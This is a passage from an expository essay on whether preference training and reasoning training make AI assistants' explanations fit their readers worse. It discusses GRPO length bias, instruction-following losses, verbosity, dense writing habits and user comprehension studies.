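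A typical record contains a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice between them, but not what the asker already knew. In Hu and colleagues' study, for example, 25 technology professionals and researchers with expertise in language models judged answers to a standard set of prompts. A rater in that position has to imagine what the asker knew or judge by their own knowledge, and the record doesn't show which they did.

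Such a rater is a little like the overhearers in the tangram experiments, who found descriptions meant for someone else harder to follow. The rater may want a fuller answer than the asker did. The rater also has no commit to undo, so a long answer that makes the command hard to find doesn't delay them as it would the asker.

A rating also usually covers a single exchange, so it doesn't record whether the asker would have replied "What is HEAD?" or stopped reading after the first line.

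Some invented numbers show what happens when raters have different readers in mind. Suppose that raters who imagine a beginner choose the longer Git answer 90% of the time, and raters who imagine an expert choose the shorter one 90% of the time. If there are equally many of each, the longer answer wins half the comparisons. The reward model learns to score the two answers equally, although nearly every rater had a firm preference. If 70% of the raters imagine a beginner, the longer answer wins

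$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

or 66% of the time. This is almost the same as the 65% in the earlier example, where 200 extra words won purely because of their length. From these choices alone, a reward model can't tell whether everyone slightly prefers longer answers or whether two groups want opposite things.

Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because none of them would contain the missing fact. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that many different reward functions can explain any set of comparisons, however large. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes preference training as reducing varied, context-dependent values to a single score. Having several people rate each pair would at least reveal disagreement, but Saito and colleagues used data with only one human rating per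 prompt.

Ratings by the people who asked would be better, but the reward model would still need some evidence of what each person knew, which the prompt only sometimes provides. A question about moving HEAD back by one suggests that the asker knows Git. A reward model could learn that this question calls for a short answer if the raters knew enough about Git to notice the clue. The question "how do I undo my last commit?" contains no such clue, so the reward model can learn only which answer the raters chose more often.

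## Why might reasoning training make the fit worse?

Reasoning training could make explanations fit their readers worse in at least six ways. Some would add padding and others would cut what the reader needs, so evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for another. Only a few studies compare the same model before and after reasoning training, and they measure correctness, length or how well the model follows instructions, not how well an explanation suits its reader.

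### A reward with no listener in it

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right six times. A school pupil could follow three of the correct solutions, but only a mathematician could follow the other three. The checking program gives all six a reward of 1, so training makes all six more likely. If the model could already write for a pupil, this reward would do nothing to preserve that skill.

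Nothing in the reward works against the skill either, so the skill would get worse only as a side effect of other changes. In preference training, the penalty for drifting from the starting version limits such side effects. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this penalty keeps the model's answers within the range that the reward model can score accurately. A program that checks answers stays accurate however much the model changes, so developers can drop the penalty to save memory and computing time. Dropping it also removes a limit on drift in everything the program doesn't check, including how the model writes.

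DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the clearest example of a reasoning-trained model whose output is hard to read. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, rewarding only accuracy and a required format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes its output as poorly readable and prone to switching between languages. But R1-Zero was never trained to be an assistant, so it doesn't show that reasoning training makes an assistant lose the ability to tailor its answers.

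DeepSeek then built R1, the version most people used, with extra stages to fix these faults. It trained the model to imitate examples that people had corrected, rewarded it for keeping to one language, and finally used reinforcement learning in which learned reward models scored its general answers. Because R1 also had something close to preference training, its faults can't be attributed to reasoning training alone.

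Research on other abilities suggests that reinforcement learning causes less drift than imitation does. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics kept their performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some. Reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of only a few relevant tokens, while imitation changed those of many irrelevant ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly reports that, after training on mathematics alone, the imitation-trained model fell below its starting point on some skills, while the one trained by reinforcement learning kept a more even profile.

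In *ELI-WHY*, DeepSeek R1 Distill hardly changed the reading level of its explanations between elementary and high school readers. Because this model learned by imitating a reasoning model, its failure may be a reason to worry about imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

There is also some evidence of losses from reinforcement learning. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning mainly restored reasoning ability that imitation had eroded, but it also cites work in which reasoning models did worse than their base models at detecting parody. Detecting parody requires working out what the writer intended, which is closer to audience design than what most benchmarks test.

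A reward for correctness can also improve communication by accident. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) trained two small models on medical calculations and gave their reasoning traces from before and after training to five other models. When the five read traces from Llama 3.2 3B, they agreed on an answer 25% of the time before its training and 46% after, and their average accuracy rose from 25% to 44%. Training the other model also increased agreement, but not accuracy. The readers were language models, so people might not find the new traces any easier to follow.

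If drift were the main problem, assistants should get steadily worse at tailoring their explanations as reasoning training goes on, unless some other part of training rewards tailoring. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

### Weaker penalties for long mistakes

A common algorithm for reasoning training, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has a quirk that can lengthen a model's output. The model attempts each question $G$ times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$. The algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group to get its advantage:

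$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If four of eight attempts are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \min\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

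where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability that the model now gives to a token with the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. It starts at 1, and the clipping limits how much the model gains by moving it far from there.

The quirk comes from dividing by $|o_i|$. Ignoring the factor $1/G$, each token initially contributes $\hat{A}_i / |o_i|$. If a wrong answer has $\hat{A}_i = -1$, the penalty per token is 0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of the short answer ten times as strongly, so long wrong answers are more likely to persist. Among right answers, training favors short ones because they get more encouragement per token.

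This predicts that wrong answers will get longer while right ones won't. *R²PO* (2026) reports results consistent with this on 100 school mathematics problems. Between an early and a late stage of GRPO training, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while right answers stayed at 212.

Liu and colleagues tested the cause by training a small Qwen model with GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. At first, outputs got longer under both as the model improved. Under GRPO they kept growing after improvement slowed, but under Dr. GRPO they levelled off, and wrong answers ended up much shorter than under GRPO. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, but it also removes a division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by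 length, though that is the more obvious cause. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula doesn't call for it.

Two other papers trace the growth in output length to wrong attempts. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right attempts. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), GRPO favours shorter outputs when it trains only on right attempts and longer ones when it trains only on wrong attempts.

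In ordinary GRPO, these two tendencies partly cancel out. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the total encouragement for right answers equals the total discouragement for wrong ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that the bias does not have a very significant effect on GRPO but has a larger one on GSPO, a related algorithm.

The quirk is also a poor explanation for padded answers to simple questions, though it may well contribute to long reasoning traces on hard problems. A capable model nearly always knows how to undo a Git commit, and GRPO favours shorter outputs when the answer is right. In addition, $|o_i|$ counts the whole output, most of which is usually the reasoning trace.

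### Habits carried over from the trace

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to recheck a result or try a second method if doing so tends to produce the right answer. These habits are useful in the trace, but the same model writes the final answer with the trace still in its input, and it may repeat them there. The user who wanted one Git command would then get three, followed by a check that the first one works.

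The content of a reasoning trace affects the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three models. Without the hints, more than 99% of answers included an element that the models normally produce. With them, that share fell by between 73 and 92 percentage points. The experiment shows that hints in a trace can change what an answer contains, but it doesn't show that a trace full of second thoughts will produce an answer full of them.

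Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *When Thinking Fails*. They read more than 1,500 test cases by hand, looking for cases where reasoning before answering had changed whether a model followed its instructions. Reasoning often led models to make well-meant additions that nobody had asked for, such as an explanation, a translation, or a comment after a quotation that should have stood alone. However, most of the models had no reasoning training and were told to think step by step, so writing out some reasoning may be enough to cause the additions, even without reasoning training.

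If habits spread from the reasoning trace to the answer, switching reasoning off should usually shorten the answer. In YapBench, it mostly made no clear difference, which counts against this mechanism unless training has also spread the habits to answers given with reasoning off.

Marking the boundary between trace and answer might help a model keep the two separate. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 23 reasoning models and found that those without special markers around the trace generally followed instructions less well than others of similar size. They suggest that the missing boundary is the cause. But two of the models without markers belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family, whose base models followed instructions almost as badly before reasoning training.

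### What the model has read and the user hasn't

When a reasoning model writes its answer, its input includes the whole trace, but the user has usually read none of it. Suppose the model calls the soft reset "option B" in its trace and works out that the user hasn't shared the commit. Its answer might be "Option B is safe here, since it's local", which makes sense only to someone who has read the trace. This would be a new form of the curse of knowledge, and it would make answers too short or too dense.

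A trace can contain much that the question doesn't. In Pal and colleagues' medical calculations, the five models agreed on only 25% of answers without a trace, but on up to 66% when they all read the same trace. Showing users the trace isn't necessarily a good remedy, though. Fifteen computer science and healthcare researchers rated GPT-OSS-20B's traces as significantly less clear than DAPO-Qwen-32B's.

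Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's own trace leads it to leave things out. The closest test is in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026). In one scene, a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The model playing the character understands Spanish but should answer as someone who doesn't. Zhang paired each scene with a version in which the hidden fact was different, to distinguish use of the fact from lucky guesses.

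Across 11 open-weight models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. When asked separately whether the character understood the speech, 10 of the 11 models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In those same scenes, they still used the hidden fact just as often. Similarly, a model may be able to state that the user is a beginner and still write as if the user had read its reasoning trace.

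Most proprietary models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested used the hidden fact in speech at most 9 points more often than chance in the main conditions. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points in the language test, but only 3 when it reasoned at high effort. This is some evidence against the hypothesis, because more reasoning made the model better at keeping the character's knowledge separate from its own. The open-weight models, which did badly, ran with reasoning turned off, so long reasoning traces can't have caused their failures. Turning reasoning on rarely helped them.

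Role-playing also differs from explaining because the role-playing model reveals something its character couldn't know, while an explaining model would omit something its reader needs. Both errors involve losing track of who knows what, but a model could be prone to only one of them. The role-playing leaks stopped when the model received only what the character could observe. An equivalent experiment for explaining would ask a second model that hadn't seen the trace to point out what it couldn't follow in the answer.

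### Losing sight of the instructions

Users can say how much explanation they want, as in "one sentence, please" or "explain it to a beginner". If reasoning training makes a model worse at following instructions, such requests will work less well.

Fu and colleagues built MathIF to test this, using 420 mathematics problems with added instructions that a program can check. An instruction might set a word limit, ban commas or require an answer in Chinese. The best of the 23 reasoning models they tested, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 51% of the problems.

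The researchers also trained four models themselves and compared them before and after training, which most studies don't do. One group imitated the traces of a larger reasoning model, a second did this and then went through reinforcement learning, and a third had only reinforcement learning. The table converts their percentages into the number of problems, out of 420, on which the model followed every instruction.

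| Starting model | Before | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 33 | 32 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39 | 33 | 30 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41 | 34 | 36 | 33 |

Instruction-following fell in all 12 cases. Most of the drops are small enough that any one could be chance, but Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of its score with reinforcement learning and half with imitation. The models followed few instructions even before this training, so the experiment doesn't show how much an assistant that follows instructions well would lose. A small extra reward for marking off the reasoning trace brought Qwen2.5-7B's score back up to 61, but it didn't help the two Math models.

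Long reasoning traces may worsen the fit more than reinforcement learning itself does. Fu and colleagues gave a small distilled model further reinforcement learning, varying only the maximum length of its output. Before this training, the model followed every instruction on 72 problems. That number rose to 80 with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 60 with a limit of 8,000. The limits in between gave 69 and 71. Average accuracy on harder mathematics fell from 36% to 29% with the shortest limit and rose to 40% with the longest.

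A long trace puts many tokens between the instruction and the answer, which may make the model less likely to follow the instruction. When Fu and colleagues repeated the instruction at the end of the trace, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B followed every instruction rose from 44% to 59%, though the share it solved fell from 70% to 64%. A reminder might help even if distance weren't the problem, but Li and colleagues also found that models gave less weight to the words of the instruction while writing the answer if they had reasoned first.

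In the main test, 13 of 14 models got worse at following simple instructions when told to think step by step. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75% to 59%. Common failures included exceeding a word limit, though reasoning helped with some other instructions, such as producing a valid data format. The strongest models lost little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% against 83.3% for the reasoning model R1. The DeepSeek comparison isn't controlled, because R1 also had other extra training.

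This mechanism has the best evidence of the six, because researchers have changed the training and measured the result. But the tests cover instructions about commas and word counts, not instructions such as "explain it to a beginner". Failing to follow instructions also can't explain why a model pads its answer when the user gave none about length.

### Writing more when unsure

People who don't know an answer sometimes talk around it. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found similar behavior in language models and called it verbosity compensation. They asked 14 models questions with answers of at most three words, told them to be as concise as possible, and counted any longer response as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose on 29% of questions on average, and on 50% of those about long stories and film scripts.

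The five types of verbose response were repeating the question, listing several possible answers, adding needless detail, adding needless formatting, and being vague. One model was asked for the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large, when the answer was 3,029. Another was asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear and listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, which included the correct answer, bunny costumes.

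Verbose responses were less accurate than concise ones, by 12 percentage points on average, and the four models tested for uncertainty were less certain when they wrote more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out, so it starts with a safe one, such as a word from the question, and then has to write more to finish the sentence. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and hard questions could make a model both uncertain and wordy without one causing the other.

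None of the 14 models had gone through reasoning training as it is now practised, so the behaviour doesn't depend on it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer responses from reasoning models are also more often wrong. This held across six mathematics benchmarks, even among responses well short of the length limit. But those lengths include the reasoning trace, and a model naturally writes more when a problem is hard.

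Reasoning might even reduce this kind of padding, because it tends to make models more certain. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that works with images answered 200 mathematics questions repeatedly, with its earlier traces and answers still in its input. After one round, it was almost completely certain of its answer. Confidence also tended to be higher when a trace mentioned an answer more often, even when the answer was wrong. If uncertainty causes padding, a model that has become certain through reasoning should state its answer briefly, perhaps too briefly for a user who needs to know about the doubts.

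Uncertainty also can't explain why models add a paragraph about impurities and air pressure when someone asks for the freezing point of water, since the models are presumably certain of the answer.

### Overthinking simple questions

The most striking examples of excess in reasoning models come from trivial or impossible questions. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that look as if they need reasoning but don't. In one, a recipe uses 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60% and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, but the frosting uses 70 mL. The right response is to point out that this is impossible, because an equal share of the remaining 80 mL is 40 mL. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 identified the contradiction early, then wrote more than 29,000 tokens trying to resolve it.

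Reasoning models used up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on these prompts. By contrast, when researchers at the same company answered a sample of the prompts, 60% of their replies had at most 10 words.

These counts include both the trace and the final answer, so the comparison with people is unfair because nobody recorded what the people thought before replying. The reported accuracy has a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero in four of the five categories and 4% in the other, but only the first 1,000 tokens of output counted, including the trace. When the prompt explained how to handle flawed questions and there was no token limit, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average.

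Most of the excess seems to be in the reasoning trace. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 kept repeating its reasoning in the trace when given simple sentences used as controls. YapBench found no general increase in the length of final answers, so overthinking isn't evidence that users get longer explanations.

### Does preference training explain the faults better?

Preference training is a more likely cause of padding than reasoning training. Assistants were padding their answers before reasoning training became common. Singhal and colleagues also saw the same models' answers lengthen after preference training, and most of the six mechanisms lack this kind of before-and-after evidence. The models produced no reasoning traces that could have been counted as part of the answers.

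Preference training may also cause some of what looks like verbosity compensation. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested were assistants trained on human preferences, so they could have learned to add detail because raters liked it.

The evidence that preference training causes padding is strongest for models from 2023 and may not apply to assistants trained with newer reward models.

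Preference training can't explain every fault. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's output became hard to read without any preference training, and the Qwen models in Fu and colleagues' experiment became worse at following instructions with none between the two measurements. Reasoning training or the imitation of reasoning models must have caused these faults.

The causes of omissions are harder to identify. A model might leave out a step because the step is already in its reasoning trace, because a correctness reward never required it, or because a rater preferred the tidier answer. A rater who already knows Git may not notice that an answer for a beginner doesn't explain what happens to their files, and a program that checks only the command won't detect the omission.

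## Are shorter answers easier to understand?

Shorter answers aren't reliably easier to understand. They give the reader less to read, but some ways of saving words make each sentence harder to follow. Studies of people using AI assistants suggest that whether extra length helps or hurts depends on how the answer is written and who is reading it.

### Habits that slow readers down

In October 2026, Clark and colleagues published counts of how often six writing habits appear in AI-generated text. Most of these habits tend to make an answer shorter but harder to read.

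Rare word pairs are the simplest example of how shortening can make text harder to read. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a test "was verified red", which presumably means that the test failed when it should have. People read predictable words faster, so a writer who cuts those words leaves the ones that take longer to read. Clark and colleagues counted neighboring words that never occur together in a large reference collection, and measured how surprising each word was given the two before it.

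Stacked nouns are groups of three or more nouns that modify one another. The reader has to work out which belong together, and may get it wrong at first. The newspaper headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" seems to describe a squad that helped a dog bite someone.

Readers have to revise their first guess about a word's part of speech when a noun is used as a verb, as in "calendar it". They also have to reconsider a sentence when a verb that normally needs a living subject has a lifeless one. For example, one assistant wrote that a piece of code "swallows that and returns False" instead of explaining that the code ignores an error. Readers use the difference between living and lifeless things to work out who is doing what, so the shorter wording misleads them.

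The other two habits strain memory. "The book the professor wrote" is harder to read than "the professor who wrote the book" because the reader must remember "book" until they reach "wrote" and learn its role. Clark and colleagues counted how often models also dropped the optional "that", as in this example. They also measured the distance between related words in other sentences. In "the commit you made before lunch on Friday broke the build", six words separate "commit" from "broke".

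### Comparing the models with people and with themselves

Clark and colleagues collected text from nine recent models, including four Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.6, and from five smaller open models. Models chatted with a simulated user about everyday topics such as taking up the guitar at 40, fixed bugs in five software projects, and wrote essays on school assignments. The researchers compared this text with human text: film and television subtitles for the chats, a question-and-answer site for the coding, and 2,934 highly graded essays by American school students for the essays.

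All nine recent models used rare word pairs more often than people did, and more often used verbs that suit living things with lifeless subjects. In conversation, most of them also strung more nouns together, dropped "that" more often and put related words further apart.

The first two results depend only on the essays. In the other settings, the researchers used the human text to judge which word pairs were rare, so they couldn't also use it as the comparison, and they didn't count its lifeless subjects. The essay writers were in grades 6 to 12, and a model that uses more unusual word pairs than a 15-year-old might still be easy for an adult to read. But the researchers left the students' spelling mistakes in, which should have added rare pairs to the human essays and narrowed the gap.

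The second comparison doesn't require matching human text. Clark and colleagues used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording, so "calendar it" might come back as "put it on your calendar". If a habit becomes rarer after translation, the model could have written the same thing more plainly.

In almost all the recent models, rare word pairs became less common after translation. Nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects mostly became rarer too. Clauses without "that" also became rarer, while clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests the models had been leaving out the optional word. The changes were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suspect models compress more in a long exchange, but the essays also differed in genre.

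Translation software tends to replace less common wording with common wording in any text, so a drop doesn't prove much by itself. The differences between models are better evidence, because the same round-trip translation changed the word pairs of the Llama models and the Olmo base model only slightly. The software therefore can't fully explain the larger changes in recent models.

### Olmo and Claude

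The Olmo results are the most direct evidence on reasoning training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 family, the effects grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, the reasoning model. Instruct still resembled the student essays on word pairs and verbs, but Think showed effects as large as those of the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 Instruct, an assistant that doesn't reason before answering, changed little in translation. Turning a model into an assistant therefore doesn't have to produce these habits.

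Reasoning training isn't the only possible cause of the difference between Instruct and Think, because their training also differed in other ways. The test conditions differed too. The base model can't chat, so it wrote only essays, and a technical fault gave Think a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message).

The Claude results show that the trend toward denser writing in reasoning models can reverse. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of these habits, and in eight of them the margins of error didn't overlap. Both models had their thinking mode on. Anthropic may have trained for readability, or the improvement may be a side effect of something else.

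### What a small model learned from a length penalty

Clark and colleagues think that training for correct answers, combined with pressure to use few tokens, rewards dense writing. They tested the effect of token pressure by training a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences. In one description, "he" mailed "a book" to "the kids". "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" were both correct, but the first is one token shorter.

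The model earned 1 for a correct sentence in the right format and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty $\lambda$ for each token. They trained it with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by length, so the quirk that protects long mistakes played no part. In half of the 24 training runs, they also penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, with strength $\beta = 0.04$. If the short sentence saves $\Delta$ tokens, the best possible model under these rules has

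$$\frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} = \frac{P_0(\text{short})}{P_0(\text{long})} \times e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model's probability. Suppose the starting model uses the two sentences equally often and the short one saves one token. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the share of short sentences should rise from 50% to 56%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it should rise to 92%. With no drift penalty, the formula sets no limit, and the preference keeps growing until training stops.

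With the drift penalty, the model's preference for short sentences rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the drift penalty, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it had practiced. Clark and colleagues then tested the model on six constructions it hadn't practiced.

| Short version | Long version | Did training increase the preference for the short version? |
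|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | Yes |
| spoke slowly so we could follow | spoke slowly so that we could follow | Yes |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Only without the drift penalty |
| ate all the cookies | ate all of the cookies | Little room: the model already preferred it |
| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |
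| left early to catch the train | left early in order to catch the train | No |

The model had therefore learned to omit "that" in new places, but it hadn't learned a general rule to save words. It is unclear whether a larger model trained for longer would generalize further.

None of the short versions in the table is hard to read, but the penalized model lost the ability to choose between short and long versions. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the information out for the listener. The penalized model dropped it whether or not a reader would have needed it. The reward couldn't reflect this very small loss of audience design because both versions were correct.

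When the reward depended only on correctness, with no length penalty and nothing to limit drift, the share of short sentences ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed. The correctness reward let an unchecked habit drift, as the first of the six mechanisms predicts, but it was the length penalty that pushed the habit toward density. Checkable rewards don't have to include a length penalty, and reasoning training often lengthens a model's output, so this experiment can't show that reasoning training by itself makes answers dense.

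The study doesn't measure human comprehension either. Clark and colleagues infer that the text is hard to read from earlier experiments in which similar features slowed readers down. But their counts also include phrases that few people would find hard, such as "the job you hate", "money market funds" and "mirrors" used as a verb. The recent models' text has more of the features that tend to slow reading, but we don't know how much longer users take to read it or how often they misunderstand it.

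### When users ask again

In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analyzed more than 84,000 conversations about finance or health from volunteers in the United States, who shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories from July to October 2025. They took it as a sign of difficulty when a user repeated or rephrased an earlier request, or said they hadn't understood the answer ("I don't get your answer").

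Users who got longer answers were slightly less likely to repeat a request. In both subjects, the odds were about 0.3% lower for each additional word in the average answer, or roughly a quarter lower for an extra 100 words. Perhaps the longer answers left out less. But the analysis didn't adjust for the number of messages in a conversation. If short answers lead to more back-and-forth, users will have more chances to repeat themselves even if they understand everything.

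In finance conversations, the effect of length also depended on information density, which Wang and colleagues measured as the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives divided by the number of other words. Users were less likely to say they were confused by longer answers when density was low, and more likely when it was high. The two trends crossed between 150 and 200 words, though that range applies only to this model and these conversations. We would expect this pattern if extra words help when they spell things out and hurt when they add more to take in. However, it didn't appear in health conversations.

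One interaction did appear in both subjects, between answer length and variety of vocabulary. Among short answers, those with a more varied vocabulary went with less repeated prompting, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer, and in finance it disappeared at around 600 words. Varied vocabulary might mean that a short answer covers more material, while in a long answer it might mean that the reader has more new terms to keep track of. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "complexity budget", in which a reader can cope with one kind of difficulty if the others are modest. They present this as an interpretation because they did not measure how much difficulty readers could cope with.

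Simple style rules didn't work well. Answers with more headings, bullets and bold type were associated with more repeated requests in both health and finance, but also with fewer complaints of confusion in health. Among finance answers that scored as easy to read, longer ones were associated with more confusion. An answer made of short, plain sentences can still contain many conditions and alternatives to compare.

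What the user wanted often mattered more than the length of the answer. In finance conversations, the odds that a user complained of confusion were about 2.6 times as high when they were trying to learn about a subject, and about three-quarters as high when they simply asked for a fact. A shorter answer won't necessarily help someone with an unfamiliar subject, because the ideas themselves may be difficult.

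People chose their own assistants and questions, so these results are correlations. Gemini users' odds of repeating a request were around four times those of ChatGPT users, even after the researchers adjusted for the measured features of the answers. Either the two groups differed, or the assistants' answers differed in ways that counting words and headings doesn't detect.

Users also have to notice a misunderstanding before they can ask about it. In this kind of data, someone who misunderstands a fluent answer and leaves looks the same as someone who understood it.

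### When readers don't notice

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether people could catch mistakes in AI explanations of different lengths. They gave 24 working adults 15 critical-thinking problems, each with an explanation and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5. For seven problems, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning unchanged. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the participants judged whether each was correct.

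Participants recognized a wrong answer an estimated 54% of the time when it was medium-length, 31% when it was long and 25% when it was short. When the answer was right, they said so 72% to 81% of the time, and length made little difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may give people enough structure to think with but not so much that it overwhelms them.

This experiment is too small to show that medium-length explanations make mistakes easier to catch. It included only seven wrong answers, two or three for each length, so the medium-length mistakes may just have been easier to spot. The margins of error are also wide, running from 36% to 71% for the medium length. The question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. People who read medium-length explanations caught mistakes about as often as if they had guessed, and the other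 lengths seem to have misled people. The experiment does show that a short explanation can mislead as badly as a long one.

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on what happens when people also see a model's reasoning. With help from an AI assistant, 559 people solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only the assistant's answers, another read the full reasoning trace before they could reveal the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning with the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the models got five out of ten right, so a participant who always copied the assistant would score 5.

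| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| Average time (minutes) | 43 | 51 | 59 |

People who read full traces solved fewer problems than either of the other groups, but thought they had done just as well. Their comments suggest why. About 35% of them mostly took their answers from the assistant, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". Around 10% found the traces a burden, and some of them asked the assistant to shorten or simplify them.

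The full traces came from a different model, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, because GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning. The two models solved the same number of problems, but they may have made different mistakes or explained themselves more or less persuasively. Comparing answers alone with answers plus summaries avoids this problem, since both came from GPT-5. Adding a summary raised people's trust without improving their scores. The extra reading may also have added time, but much of the difference in time probably came from the three additional questions that people who saw reasoning had to answer about each problem.

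The groups reported nearly the same workload, even though one of them did worse. Both groups that saw reasoning found the assistant more interesting and exciting to use, and people who rated it higher on this tended to overestimate their own scores by more. Asking people how hard they worked, or how much they liked an answer, may therefore miss the harm.

People can also trust long explanations more than they should. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. They judged the answers better when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, so a brief statement of uncertainty can help readers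 more than a longer explanation.

This is a different error from the one in Grice's example, where needless evidence makes the listener less sure. Which error occurs may depend on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows that a fact is simple will wonder why the writer is defending it, while one who doesn't may take the length as a sign of care.

### Why experts and novices need different lengths

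The effort a text takes depends on the reader as well as the words. Cognitive load theory, which Wang and colleagues use to interpret their results, is based on the limits of working memory. A passage is difficult when the reader has to keep several new things in mind and relate them to one another. A beginner who reads the note "soft-reset to parent, index-preserving" has to find out what a soft reset, a parent and an index are, and the explanation of each is likely to mention the others. An expert recognizes the phrase as one familiar operation.

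Instruction that helps beginners can therefore become redundant for people who know more, or even make things harder for them. Educational psychologists call this the expertise-reversal effect, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2003 paper on it by Slava Kalyuga and others. An expert has to read past the sentence explaining what a commit is and may wonder, like the readers in Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiments, why anyone would state the obvious.

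The effect comes from research on teaching, so it may not apply exactly to someone who wants a command to run and has no interest in learning. Experts and novices need different content, and any difference in length follows from that, so experts don't always need shorter answers.

An answer with fewer words can take longer to understand. As a rough estimate, assume that people read 250 words a minute and that a beginner needs a minute to look up each of two unfamiliar terms in the dense note above. The note has four words, counting hyphenated words as one, and takes about a second to read. The beginner's answer from the opening example, including its explanation of `--hard`, has 56 words and takes about 13 seconds. The note saves an expert about 12 seconds, but it takes a beginner about two minutes, including the lookups, which is about nine times as long as the longer answer takes.

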